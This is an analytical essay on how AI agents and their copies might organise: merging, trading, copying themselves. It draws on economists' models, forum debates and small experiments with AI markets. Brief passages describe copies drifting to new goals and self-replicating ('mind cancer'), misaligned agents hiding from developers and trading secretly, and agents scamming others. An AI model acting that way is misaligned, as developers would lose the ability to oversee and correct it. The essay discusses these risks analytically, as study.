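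In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies review every product, and a central AI absorbs what they learn. Patel asks why such a firm would ever pay another firm's markup when it could create the same staff itself. He was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. An agency problem would also remain between shareholders and the AI managers, because the managers would know almost everything while shareholders would know no more than they do today.

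### Dai and Shah on running a giant firm

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Dai's argument in the comments on the post. In Shah's experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, rather than that Shah wanted something different from the company. Copies that agree on everything might still need a lot of effort to communicate the plan to each other.

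Dai replied with a model that he credited to Robin Hanson. In it, each division runs as if it were a separate company, and a chief executive "looks for rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities". This is selective intervention again. Dai argued that if the staff all want the same thing, a merged company can do at least as well as its parts, so costs unrelated to conflicting values cannot make separate companies more efficient.

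The reply works only if the chief executive can recognise those chances, and even an honest one can make mistakes. Suppose headquarters intervenes ten times. It gains 60 once, but the other nine interventions are mistakes and it loses 7 each time. The merged company is then 3 worse off than if its divisions had been independent. To avoid doing harm, an agent must know when it doesn't know enough to improve on a division's decision.

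Shah raised another problem, which was that divisions of one company no longer compete with outside firms, so the company loses what it could learn from seeing which firms succeed and which fail. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and headquarters could close those that lost money, though he admitted it might be hard to tell how much a loss-making division was helping the others. Shah had assumed that every division would become a monopoly in its field, in which case headquarters would have nothing to replace a bad one with.

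By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests cause most of the cost of running large organisations. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had once said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what the other causes were but got no answer.

They also disagreed about politics. Dai expected that some countries would put their whole economies under one AGI and outgrow the rest. Shah pointed out that a country does not disappear just because it is less efficient. Shah also thought that laws against monopoly exist mainly because voters fear concentrated power. Dai agreed that this was part of the reason, but thought that countries which kept such laws might survive only with less and less influence. Shulman had earlier warned that if economies doubled in size every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms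 could soon become far weaker than one that allowed them.

### One price instead of two

Size also brings some gains unrelated to managing staff. For example, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* mentions that monopolies in different industries can charge each other less after they merge. This gain is easy to calculate for complementary goods, which customers want only together.

Suppose one seller makes processors and another makes operating systems, and neither has any costs. Customers buy 12 − *P* pairs when a pair costs *P*. If the operating system costs 4, a processor seller who charges *p* sells 8 − *p* and earns *p*(8 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is 4. The operating system seller faces the same calculation, so each charges 4. Customers then buy four pairs at 8 each, and the sellers earn 32 between them. A single owner of both products would earn *P*(12 − *P*), which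 is greatest when *P* is 6. It would sell six pairs and earn 36, and customers would pay less per pair. Separate sellers charge too much because each ignores how its own price reduces the other's sales.

The problem grows with the number of sellers. If customers needed five components from five separate sellers, each would charge 2, the set would cost 10, and the sellers would earn only 20 in total. An AI service that combines the work of many specialist agents could have this problem if each specialist were hard to replace. If several agents offered the same component, competition would push its price down.

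Two sellers can also get the full 36 without merging, by signing a contract in which each agrees to charge 3. Someone would have to check that they kept to it, because a seller who secretly charged 4.5 would earn 20.25 instead of 18 and leave its partner with 13.5. The contract is worthwhile if writing and enforcing it costs less than the 4 it gains them, and better than a merger if it costs less than merging.

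In the 1999 exchange about Intel and Microsoft, Dai preferred such a contract to a merger. Hanson worried about secret discounts, and Dai answered that courts would enforce this agreement, unlike a cartel's, and that patent licences also need monitoring. He suggested that each company could give stock options to the people who set the other's prices. In the example, if each seller received half of their joint earnings, both would want a total price of 6 and neither would gain by raising its own price, though they would still have to trust each other's accounts.

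An agent that made both goods with its own copies would charge 6 without any contract. But if a contract costs 1 per period, copying saves at most 1 per period. An agent that had to spend 50 learning to design processors would need 50 periods to recover it, assuming it could make them just as cheaply. Better contracts therefore weaken the case for both copying and merging.

### How many copies can work together?

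The argument that copies escape the limits on firm size assumes that they coordinate well, which is a separate matter from how good each one is at its job. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, keep the two apart. In their example, a firm with *m* workers produces

output per worker = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

*L* is the firm's competence at its tasks, and *y* measures how well its workers coordinate. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which rise quickly at first and then level off; φ (phi) sets their size. The last term shrinks as the firm grows if *y* is below 1, because each worker has more colleagues to keep track of. Output per worker is greatest when

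*m* = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this formula because doubling *L* doubles output per worker at every size, which leaves the best size unchanged. With φ at 1.75, the best size is 6 workers when *y* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. When *y* is 1 or more, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. An agent far more capable than its rivals would therefore still run small teams of copies if the copies interfered with one another's work.

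In the model, once coordination passes 1 and the market is large enough, almost all output comes from firms nearly as big as the market. In a small market, demand runs out before size brings much advantage, so smaller firms can survive. Imas and colleagues describe current AI models as still fairly poor at coordinating. They also expect regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single giant firm in practice.

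The threshold is sharp only in very large markets. Growing from a thousand copies to a million raises output per copy by about 7 per cent if *y* is 1.01, and lowers it by about as much if *y* is 0.99. Small obstacles that the formula leaves out, such as the difficulty of finding enough computing power in one place, could matter more than either effect. The formula also doesn't explain why copies would coordinate well or badly, because the modeller chooses the value of *y*.

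Even copies that coordinate perfectly have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the same example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score and average writing score, which is low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would easily beat any of these people working alone. A thousand copies of it would still have a competence of 4, so the mixed firm would produce more per worker at the same size and level of coordination. The AI could improve by hiring a better writer, buying writing from another agent, or training some of its copies to write.

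### Why the change could be sudden

Firms don't necessarily grow gradually when the cost of running an organisation falls gradually. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models how internet companies became conglomerates by buying other firms. Each firm in the model owns scarce capabilities, which might include skill at analysing customer data. These capabilities determine how well it competes in different markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split into smaller firms, or acquire capabilities that nobody owns. An industry is stable when none of these moves is profitable. Chen and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm and found that both can jump as more markets come to value the same capabilities.

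Hadfield and Koh apply this model to AI. They write that as AI lowers organisational costs, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Shared capabilities and lower organisational costs both increase the number of combinations worth making.

A simpler network (not the model in the paper) shows how a sudden shift can happen. It has 1,000 industries with one firm in each, and randomly placed links between industries that one owner could run more cheaply than two. Firms merge along every link, so each firm ends up owning all the industries connected to its own, directly or through others. If each industry has half a link on average, the largest firm will rarely cover more than 20 industries. With one and a half links on average, it will cover about 580, and with two, about 800. Falling organisational costs add links a few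 at a time, so the largest firm stays small for a long while, then starts to grow rapidly when the average passes one, because each takeover then tends to lead to at least one more.

This network is more prone to giant firms than a real economy because it assumes that a merger along one link leads to mergers along all the others. A group of 580 industries might be expensive to run even if each linked pair is cheap to run. AI weakens the assumption in Chen and colleagues' model that capabilities are scarce. Two firms may have to merge if both need the same irreplaceable team, but if the team is a set of model weights, its owner can license a copy to each firm. A sudden shift to giant firms is more likely if owners refuse to license their models, or if a capability depends on something they cannot copy, such as a power supply.

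### Specialists and outside suppliers

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) doubted that AI would favour giant agents. He was defending a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson calls a set of tasks "lumpy" if splitting it among different suppliers would make it much less efficient. He accepted the usual reasons for making things in-house, such as the need for close coordination, but argued that smaller firms tend to be more efficient when those reasons don't apply. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would end with a few enormous firms, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large.

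This history is weaker evidence about copies than about people, because Dai argues that copies remove the cost that kept human firms small. Hanson's comparison with software is less open to that objection, because programs have no conflicting interests and beginners still often overestimate how easy it is to build a large one without dividing it into parts. But a program with many parts can still have a single owner, so the need for structure does not by itself give an agent a reason to buy from outsiders.

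AI also makes dealing with outsiders cheaper. Klein and Wieczorek predict that this will favour small, specialised producers, at least where knowledge changes quickly and common standards are possible, but that companies supplying the models and computing power may become very large. Thousands of small firms could then be using copies of the same model. The firms would still count as separate agents unless the copies shared a goal of their own.

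Cost is another argument for specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. For a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The paper also acknowledges that copies can exchange information very quickly and may have fewer conflicts if they come from one base model.

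However, an agent could train its own specialists. Suppose a full copy costs 10 per job, and an outside specialist costs 7, with 3 for the work and 4 for the transaction. The agent could instead spend 500 to train a small specialist that also does each job for 3. This saves 4 per job compared with buying, so training is cheaper after 125 jobs. Training can change a model's goals as well as its skills, so the agent might have to spend another 500 checking that the specialist still shared its goals, which would raise the break-even point to 250 jobs. With these figures, an agent would train specialists for its common tasks and buy help with rare ones.

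Some useful assets, such as data, do not come with an agent's weights. Patel expects data and other intellectual property to become the main asset that distinguishes automated firms. General Motors could create as many engineers as it liked and still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving system. It would have to collect its own data, buy access to Tesla's or do without.

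### Losing rivals and second opinions

Patel gives another reason why one giant firm is not inevitable, taken from the essayist Gwern Branwen. A firm needs some outside measure of whether its internal plans succeed, and in a market economy profits and losses provide it. Separate accounts, as Dai proposed, supply this measure for a division that sells to outside customers, but they are much less informative for one that sells only to other divisions at prices set by headquarters. An agent that controlled the whole economy could set every price, so it would need another way to learn that it was wasting resources.

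Rivals also try things that one agent might not. If ten firms each back a different design, and each design has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97 per cent. Copies that all reach the same judgement would back a single design and fail 70 per cent of the time. One agent could back all ten, but it would have to keep funding nine designs it thought were worse than its first choice.

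Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5 per cent of its jobs, and each error costs 1,000. An independent checker that misses 5 per cent of errors would reduce the expected loss from 50 a job to 2.5. A copy might share the blind spot behind four out of five errors and miss all of those, which would leave an expected loss of about 40. The agent would therefore benefit from using an outsider if the extra expense, including transaction costs, were less than about 38 a job. The benefit would be smaller if the outsider had learnt from the same data and made similar mistakes.

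Hadfield and Koh warn that such shared errors could spread through an economy where many firms use copies of one agent. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The crash shows how quickly machines can amplify a shock, but those trading programs were not copies of one agent, so it offers little evidence of how much more alike copies would be.

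### Distance and divergence

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that removing coordination costs could let minds grow far larger than any human organisation. Millidge (2025), *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, compares an AI with a pharaoh who has to send a general to expand his empire, and whose general may decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

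Contact takes time, however, because no signal can travel faster than light. Millidge imagines a mind spread around a star, where a signal would take several minutes to cross. Such a mind could have a thought that used all its parts only about once every few minutes. A copy sent to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait more than eight years for a reply, so it would have to make nearly all its decisions itself. On Earth the delay is a fraction of a second, which matters for trading shares but hardly prevents one agent from running factories on several continents.

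Divergence could become a problem even among nearby copies. Copies that do different work learn different things, and some may end up with different goals. If each copy had a 1 in 100,000 chance of developing different goals each year, an agent could expect one case a century with a thousand copies and ten a year with a million.

Most such copies might do little harm, but Millidge worries that some might start to reproduce for their own benefit, which he calls "mind cancer". A single copy that doubled its numbers every month would have more than a million descendants after 20 months. The original agent would have to find it well before then, and could not rely entirely on its other copies to report it, since they might have changed too. An agent that expected this would inspect its copies regularly. It would stop adding copies when the cost of inspecting one more, plus the risk it brought,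 exceeded the cost of buying the same work from somebody else.

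## What changes when communication is almost free

A mind that stays in constant contact with its copies needs cheap communication, and so do two strangers haggling over a price. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase wrote that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger by making it cheaper to organise work in distant places. He added in a note that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, so firms would become smaller if the telephone helped buyers and sellers more than it helped managers.

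### Which cost falls more

In the earlier example, buying a task cost 12 and organising the *n*th task inside the firm cost 2*n*. Suppose the firm now needs twenty tasks instead of ten, and a new technology halves one or both of these costs.

| Change | Buying a task | Organising the *n*th task | Tasks kept inside | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2*n* | 6 | 210 |
| Market cost halves | 6 | 2*n* | 3 | 114 |
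| Internal cost halves | 12 | *n* | 12 | 174 |
| Both halve | 6 | *n* | 6 | 105 |

The firm saves the most when both costs halve, but it keeps the same six tasks inside as before.

That result depends on production cost being the same everywhere. If an outside supplier can do each task for 4 less, the firm keeps four tasks in-house at the old costs and only two once both costs have halved. *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries* (Hitt, 1999) describes a 1987 argument of this kind by Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin. Outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply, because they are larger or more specialised, but buying from them takes more coordination. So when all coordination gets cheaper, firms should buy more. By the same reasoning, an agent should integrate more if its own copies are the cheaper producers. If they can do each task for 4 less than any outsider, the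 agent keeps eight tasks at the old costs and ten after both halve.

Now suppose both costs fall by 99 per cent, to 0.12 and 0.02*n*. With equal production costs the firm still keeps six tasks, but the choice barely affects total cost. If either the firm or the supplier can produce for just 1 less per task, it gets all twenty tasks. At the old costs, the same difference would have moved the boundary by at most one task. Hitt similarly expected that as coordination became nearly free, it would matter less to where firms' boundaries lie, and that other things would matter more, such as how to organise and motivate people whose knowledge is the company's main asset.

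### If merging and trading cost nothing

If every transaction cost and every governance cost were zero, merging and trading would give the same result. The chemistry and astronomy agents had 100 machines between them, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their successor put 69 to work on compounds and 31 on star maps. A contract could require two separate agents to use the same split and to respond to every later event as the successor would. If the agents could write, check and enforce that contract at no cost, and could also design, inspect and run the successor at no cost, they would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

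A contract and a merger would give the same result only if the agents struck the same bargain in both. An agent that starts with 90 machines can demand better terms than one that starts with 10, whether they are negotiating a contract or how much weight a merged agent would give to each one's goals.

Even when communication is free, agents still face substantial transaction costs. An agent may be able to send a million messages for free but still be unable to verify the replies or enforce a fine. The choice between merging and trading depends on costs like these.

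### Forecasts of more exchange

Several writers expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but the prediction doesn't specify a direction. Most of their examples concern consumers. A person soon tires of haggling, but an agent could start negotiating with many owners at once in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

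Agents could also make better market rules practical. In deferred acceptance, a method David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each worker applies to their first choice of employer. Each employer holds the best applications so far and rejects the rest. Rejected workers then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got. But everyone has to rank all their options, which few people would do for thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could work out these rankings from conversation and past choices.

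Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about the overall effect. Many economists expected the internet to even out prices by making them easy to compare, but this largely didn't happen. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents by finding more elaborate ways to hide the true price. The shopper's agent may also belong to the platform, an arrangement they compare to a bowling alley lending shoes to its customers. Such an agent could save a shopper hours of searching and still steer them towards whatever the platform wants to sell, so the shopper exchanges a transaction cost for an agency cost.

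Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, expects a great variety of specialised agents. Each person would have an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. In one example, a delivery truck's agent is planning a route down a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents quote a fee for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of another route.

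Such deals are rare today because they cost more to arrange than they save. Suppose the truck's detour would cost 3, and each of twelve households would accept 0.20 to put up with the fumes. Paying them all would cost 2.40, which is 0.60 less than the detour. Twelve conversations would cost far more than 0.60, but if agents could arrange the deal for 0.01, it would go ahead.

Cheap bargaining also gives each household a chance to hold out. If one asks for 1 instead of 0.20, the total rises to 3.20 and the truck takes the detour. Krier suggests that neighbours could submit their lowest prices privately and make a single joint offer, and that people who claim very high prices could pay a tax on the amount they claim. Someone must also decide beforehand whether households have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to pass, since that determines who pays whom. Krier keeps the state as the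 enforcer of contracts, because a court has to make the trucking company pay if it refuses. Misaligned agents that hide from their developers could also exchange messages cheaply, but they would have no courts to enforce their agreements.

The essay is mostly about bargains that nobody strikes now. It gives good reasons to expect more trade in total, but that trade could as easily be between large companies as between small ones.

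Klein and Wieczorek expect markets to win out over large firms where knowledge changes quickly, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. They recognise that AI can also take over monitoring and reporting inside a company, which by itself would favour larger firms. If keeping up with tax rules costs 100 a year, a specialist with fifty clients can cover that by charging each of them 2. But one agent with fifty divisions could also learn the rules once and copy the result to all of them. So small firms should avoid each learning the same thing, but they could do that either by using a specialist or by merging.

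Klein and Wieczorek also conclude that, even with a shared protocol to keep connections cheap, the fragmented economy they predict is stable only if the cost of verifying a task rises less than in proportion to the number of agents working on it. This might be true if buyers can reuse standard tests, but it would be false if every agent's output had to be consistent with every other's, because verification would then bring back the expense that the protocol removed from connections. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and predict that in a mature market, adding one more supplier will cost about the same however many there already are.

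### The forecast of a single mind

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, a forum post replying to a tweet by Krier, takes the opposite view. It treats markets as a workaround for the limits of human minds. People learn slowly, cannot copy skills from one another and cannot see one another's intentions. So they specialise, and they need prices to find out what others know and want, and contracts to rely on what others promise. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass the relevant weights to other AIs like a file. A unified AI could observe all its own parts and allocate resources among them without prices or property. The post therefore questions whether such AIs would "remain separate enough to need trade".

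Its main evidence is that the leading general models were the best available at nearly every task, with hardly any specialised models ahead of them. This is a stronger reason to expect few models than to expect few agents, because instances of one model can work towards different goals, like the two copies booking flights to Istanbul and Copenhagen.

Several commenters doubted that AIs could share knowledge so easily. One noted that an instance can copy its context to another, but that the receiver's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, eventually fills up. Another suggested that if AIs keep learning by changing their weights, two that started out identical might become too different to exchange a single skill, and cloning the whole AI might be the only way to pass it on. The post's author replied that a summary is usually enough, because people become competent at most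 jobs within three years, often much sooner, so the knowledge specific to any one job cannot be very large. One commenter eventually agreed that a single model might learn any job quickly, but not that it could hold the knowledge for all jobs at once, because important new contexts would appear as fast as the model's capacity to learn them grew.

Limited context is a reason to have many instances, but those instances would not necessarily trade with one another. Suppose an instance can hold the details of 20 jobs and a company has 10,000. The company needs 500 instances, which will spend some of their time briefing one another. If all 500 have the same goal, those briefings are internal administration, and nobody needs to set a price.

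Other commenters raised the issue of trust. One compared shared weights to a software library, which can save a programmer a lot of work but is hard to integrate and may contain something harmful. An AI that takes in another's weights has to make sure the result still serves its own interests. A second commenter expected any imperfectly aligned agent that learnt to scam people to scam other AIs too, however general its intelligence. These objections are harder to answer when the agents are misaligned. An agent that accepts another's weights for their skill at simulation might also acquire some of the other agent's interest in star maps. The post assumes a mind that can already inspect and trust its own parts. This describes growth by copying fairly well, but the post gives little reason for agents with different goals to become such a mind.

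### What cheap messages leave in place

Four costs would remain even if messages were free, and they do not fall equally on every arrangement.

| Remaining cost | Trade | Merger | Growth by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | In every deal | Until the successor takes over | Little, unless copies diverge |
| Verification | Of work and motives | Of the successor, then of its work | Mostly of work |
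| Passing on context | At every handover, with some secrets withheld | At every handover | At every handover |
| Bargaining over shares | In every deal | Once, over the weights | None |

Agents that can communicate almost freely can still lie, so they can still miss deals that would benefit both. Suppose B values a forecast at 100, and it costs A either 20 or 80 to make, with equal probability. Only A knows which. B can make one final offer. An offer of 80 always succeeds and leaves B with 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and leaves B with 80, which is worth 40 on average. So B offers 20, and half the time they lose a deal that would have been worth 20 to them jointly. A could tell B that its cost is 80, but it would say that even if its cost were 20. If A and B were copies with a shared goal, A would report its true cost. Agents planning a merger face the same problem as traders,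 since each can lie about what it wants or how strong it is until they hand over control.

Better bargaining rules can help, but they cannot prevent every missed deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller both keep their valuations private, and neither is sure that a deal would benefit both, no set of rules that is voluntary and needs no outside subsidy can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both. The theorem does not depend on how quickly or cheaply the parties can communicate.

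Cheaper messages may still favour trade here, because trade requires more negotiations. Suppose two agents expect to make 100 deals, each costing 1 unit in messages and 1 in hard bargaining. Merging would cost 20 units in messages and 150 in hard bargaining over the weights. Trading costs 200 units in total and merging costs 170, so the agents should merge. If messages become free, trading costs 100 and merging costs 150, so they should trade.

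The cost of verification depends heavily on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider an agent that can do a job itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or hire another agent, which may be a trusted partner or a stranger. A stranger is good enough for a mathematical proof, because a program can check it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Suppose messages are free, and an agent's own copy can do either job for 20 and a stranger for 15. Checking the proof costs 1 whoever wrote it, so the agent hires the stranger for a total of 16 instead of using its copy for 21. Checking a research survey for mistakes costs 2, and if a stranger wrote it, the agent must spend another 9 to find out whether the stranger slanted it. The survey therefore costs 22 from the copy and 26 from the stranger, so the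 agent uses its copy.

Tasks also differ in how much background they need. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks needing more history expose more private information, so a delegator can safely give those that need very little to agents it trusts less. An agent might therefore buy proofs on the open market and give its copies any task that involves its own plans.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the burden of moving such background between agents a *contextual transaction cost*. It includes delay, information lost in summaries, changes in meaning, and the effort of checking what arrives. Much of it arises between agents under one command, where it is a governance cost rather than a transaction cost. Whether the agents have one owner or several, small losses at each handover add up, as they do with orders in Williamson's model of a large firm. Sending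 the full record instead of a summary would lose less, but reading it uses computing power even when sending it is free. Trade makes the problem somewhat worse, because a separate agent may leave things out on purpose.

Taxes, by contrast, can fall on trade alone. Coase observed that a sales tax applies to a purchase but not to the same work inside a firm, and so tends to make firms larger. When buying a task costs 12, a tax of 1 makes little difference. When it costs 0.12, the same tax is enough to keep all twenty tasks inside. (Agents that trade in secret would presumably not pay it.)

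### When free messages make trade more expensive

The effort of sending a message can usefully discourage people from sending pointless ones. Suppose a job is worth 40 to whoever gets it. A well-suited applicant has a 20 per cent chance and a poorly suited one a 1 per cent chance. If applying takes time and effort worth 1, the first expects to gain 7 and applies, while the second expects to lose 0.6 and does not. If an AI agent can write the application with no effort from the applicant, both apply. The employer then has to read far more applications and can no longer treat an application as a sign of real interest. One reader of Krier's essay raised this objection, but had also just been impressed by an AI interviewer, which might help employers cope with the extra applications.

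Shahidi and colleagues call the problem congestion. They expect some platforms to bring back a cost, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, has introduced a way for sites to charge AI agents that crawl their pages. One person could also run thousands of agents under different names, so platforms may need proof of who is behind each one. One existing scheme scans people's irises to show that each account belongs to a different person. Such a scheme would help little in trade between agents that act for no human.

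Congestion mainly burdens trade, because each sender ignores the time its messages take from everyone else. Copies that share a goal would take that time into account, since an hour lost by any of them delays what they all want. A single owner could also order a limit on messages. Once messages are nearly free, a further fall in their price might therefore raise the transaction costs of using markets and move the boundary back towards integration.

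### What earlier information technology did

Computers lowered the cost of communication long before AI agents did, and economists have studied what happened to firms. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1991) found that investment in information technology (IT) was followed by a fall in average firm size, with the strongest effect after two to three years. The 1994 journal version compared IT capital in each industry with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. The data covered six broad sectors of the American economy between 1976 and 1989. The number of employees could have fallen because machines replaced workers, without any change in what firms bought from outside. With so few sectors, it is also hard to rule out the influence of other trends of the period.

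Hitt used finer data on 549 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Telephone surveys provided an inventory of each firm's computers. The study measured vertical integration by how far a firm's businesses could supply one another, using national figures for trade between industries, and diversification by how many unrelated industries the firm worked in. Vertical integration depends on both internal and market costs, because a firm that stops making its own parts has to buy them. Diversification should depend only on internal costs, since a carmaker that leaves the insurance business does not have to buy insurance policies to sell. If IT lowered both costs but lowered market costs more, firms with more IT should be less vertically integrated and more diversified.

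Hitt found roughly that pattern. An increase of one standard deviation in IT's share of a firm's costs reduced vertical integration by 0.74 standard deviations. Diversification rose on all three measures, but one increase was not statistically significant. The link with vertical integration also held when Hitt compared each firm with itself from year to year. It ran in both directions, because less integrated firms also went on to use more IT. However, average vertical integration in the sample hardly changed over the eight years, so IT explains differences between firms better than it explains any general shift away from making things in-house.

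Later results differ. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used Census records to study about 5,000 American firms. They found that IT raised sales and market share, especially at firms that were already large, but had a small and uncertain effect on employment. They suggest that market costs fell faster in the 1980s and 1990s, while company-wide software and cloud computing have made internal costs fall faster in the past two decades. Their statistics relate IT to sales, employment and market share, so they are better evidence that firms grew than that this explanation is correct.

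The two sets of findings are also compatible, since a firm can sell more and still buy most of its supplies. Walmart's share of the retail market grew from 9 per cent in 1987 to about 30 per cent around 2000, but it did not have to make the goods it sold. In the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a firm grows by repeating the routines of its most efficient branch at the others. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, did this with software that carried its procedures to thousands of shops. An AI agent that copies itself takes this much further, because it can copy the branch's staff as well as their instructions.

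The most useful comparison may be with trucking, where two devices lowered different costs. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Drivers in company fleets often have other duties, such as unloading and sorting cargo, and a driver who lingers over these can make up the time by speeding. From the late 1980s, some trucks had trip recorders, which logged speeds and stops for the office to read when the driver returned. Others had more advanced systems that also reported the truck's location and let the office send messages during the trip. Recorders made drivers with several duties easier to manage, which should favour company fleets. Knowing a truck's location helps a dispatcher find it another load for the journey home, which should favour carriers, since they can look for loads from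 many customers.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of tractor-trailers from 1987, 1992 and 1997, and sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as those based in New Jersey that carried chemicals long distances in tankers. They then compared how the share of trucks in company fleets changed in groups that adopted each device.

| Groups of trucks that adopted | Company fleets, 1987 to 1992 | Company fleets, 1992 to 1997 |
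|---|---|---|
| Few devices | 54% to 54% | 57% to 55% |
| Mostly trip recorders | 50% to 54% | 50% to 54% |
| Mostly location and messaging systems | 33% to 32% | 42% to 39% |

The use of trip recorders was associated with a clear shift towards company fleets. Groups with the advanced systems shifted only slightly further towards carriers than groups with few devices did. But those systems also monitored drivers, which should have favoured company fleets, so better coordination seems to have offset that effect. Companies that were already planning to reorganise may have bought the devices for that purpose. Baker and Hubbard also leave open whether other industries would show the same pattern.

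Monitoring also affected whether drivers owned their trucks. An owner takes care of the truck without supervision, but has more reason to haggle with the company. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that fewer drivers owned their trucks where on-board computers spread, especially on long journeys. They also found that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with a computer on board. Companies could watch the driving directly instead of relying on ownership to encourage care.

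AI agents will probably get both kinds of tool. Software that finds a partner with spare capacity at short notice resembles the location systems and should favour trade. Software that reads an agent's logs and reports how it used its time resembles the trip recorder, which mattered because drivers had aims of their own. This monitoring would be of little use to copies that share a goal, but very useful to an agent in charge of others with different goals, because it could catch machine time diverted to star maps. Better monitoring might therefore favour common command over either a merger or a workforce of copies, unless it helped buyers check outside suppliers just as much.

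## What experiments with present AI agents show

Researchers who study AI agents can give the same job to one model, to a team with a manager and to a set of competing bidders, then compare the cost and quality of the work. Baker and Hubbard, by contrast, had to compare trucking companies that had already chosen their own arrangements.

### One model, a manager or a market

In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a 2026 essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan compared three ways of organising AI models on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a manager model split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for each task, and if a judge rejected the winner's answer, another model could try.

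The market scored 7.2 out of 10 on average and cost $1.34 in total. The model working alone also scored 7.2 and cost $1.69. The manager's team scored 6.7 and cost $5.33, about four times as much as the market.

The averages combine very different results from different kinds of task. On reasoning, the market scored 7.1 and the other two arrangements just over 5, largely because only the market ever solved one probability problem. On coding, the lone model was best at two tasks and tied for best at a third, because most of the coding tasks required one model to keep track of the whole design. The manager did best on a task that involved tidying up existing code, where one worker could clean up the discount rules while another handled input checking. The market often assigned coding work to the wrong model, and in 4 of its 15 coding runs no model took the job.

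Several readers of Strange Loop Canon were unconvinced. One suggested that a manager would do better on fixed, well-structured tasks because it offers repeatable results at a steady cost, while repeated attempts in a market could become very expensive on hard problems. Krishnan agreed that a manager works well when people already know how to divide a task, but thought that much of agents' current work does not divide easily. Others pointed out that only the market had a judge and a second try. A lone model that could try again after each wrong answer might have beaten the market. The manager's costs do include a governance cost for splitting, briefing and checking, but with 15 tasks and unequal chances to retry, the test provides little evidence about whether bidding itself helped.

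In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict, for each of 93 software repairs, how likely they were to succeed and how many tokens they would use. The models' actual success rates were between 75 and 81 per cent, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. When the researchers turned these predictions into bids in a simulated auction, Gemini won 85 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, which had the same success rate but predicted a lower one, won 5 per cent of the time.

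They then ran a working market on 50 of the repairs. The market solved 29, while GPT-5.2 alone, with the same tools, solved 24. To test whether the bidding was responsible, they kept the same six workers and had one model assign all the jobs. This central router solved 27, and a second run of the market solved only 23. Having several different models therefore seems to matter more than letting them bid. Even that conclusion is shaky, because the two market runs differed by six tasks, more than the gap between the market and the router.

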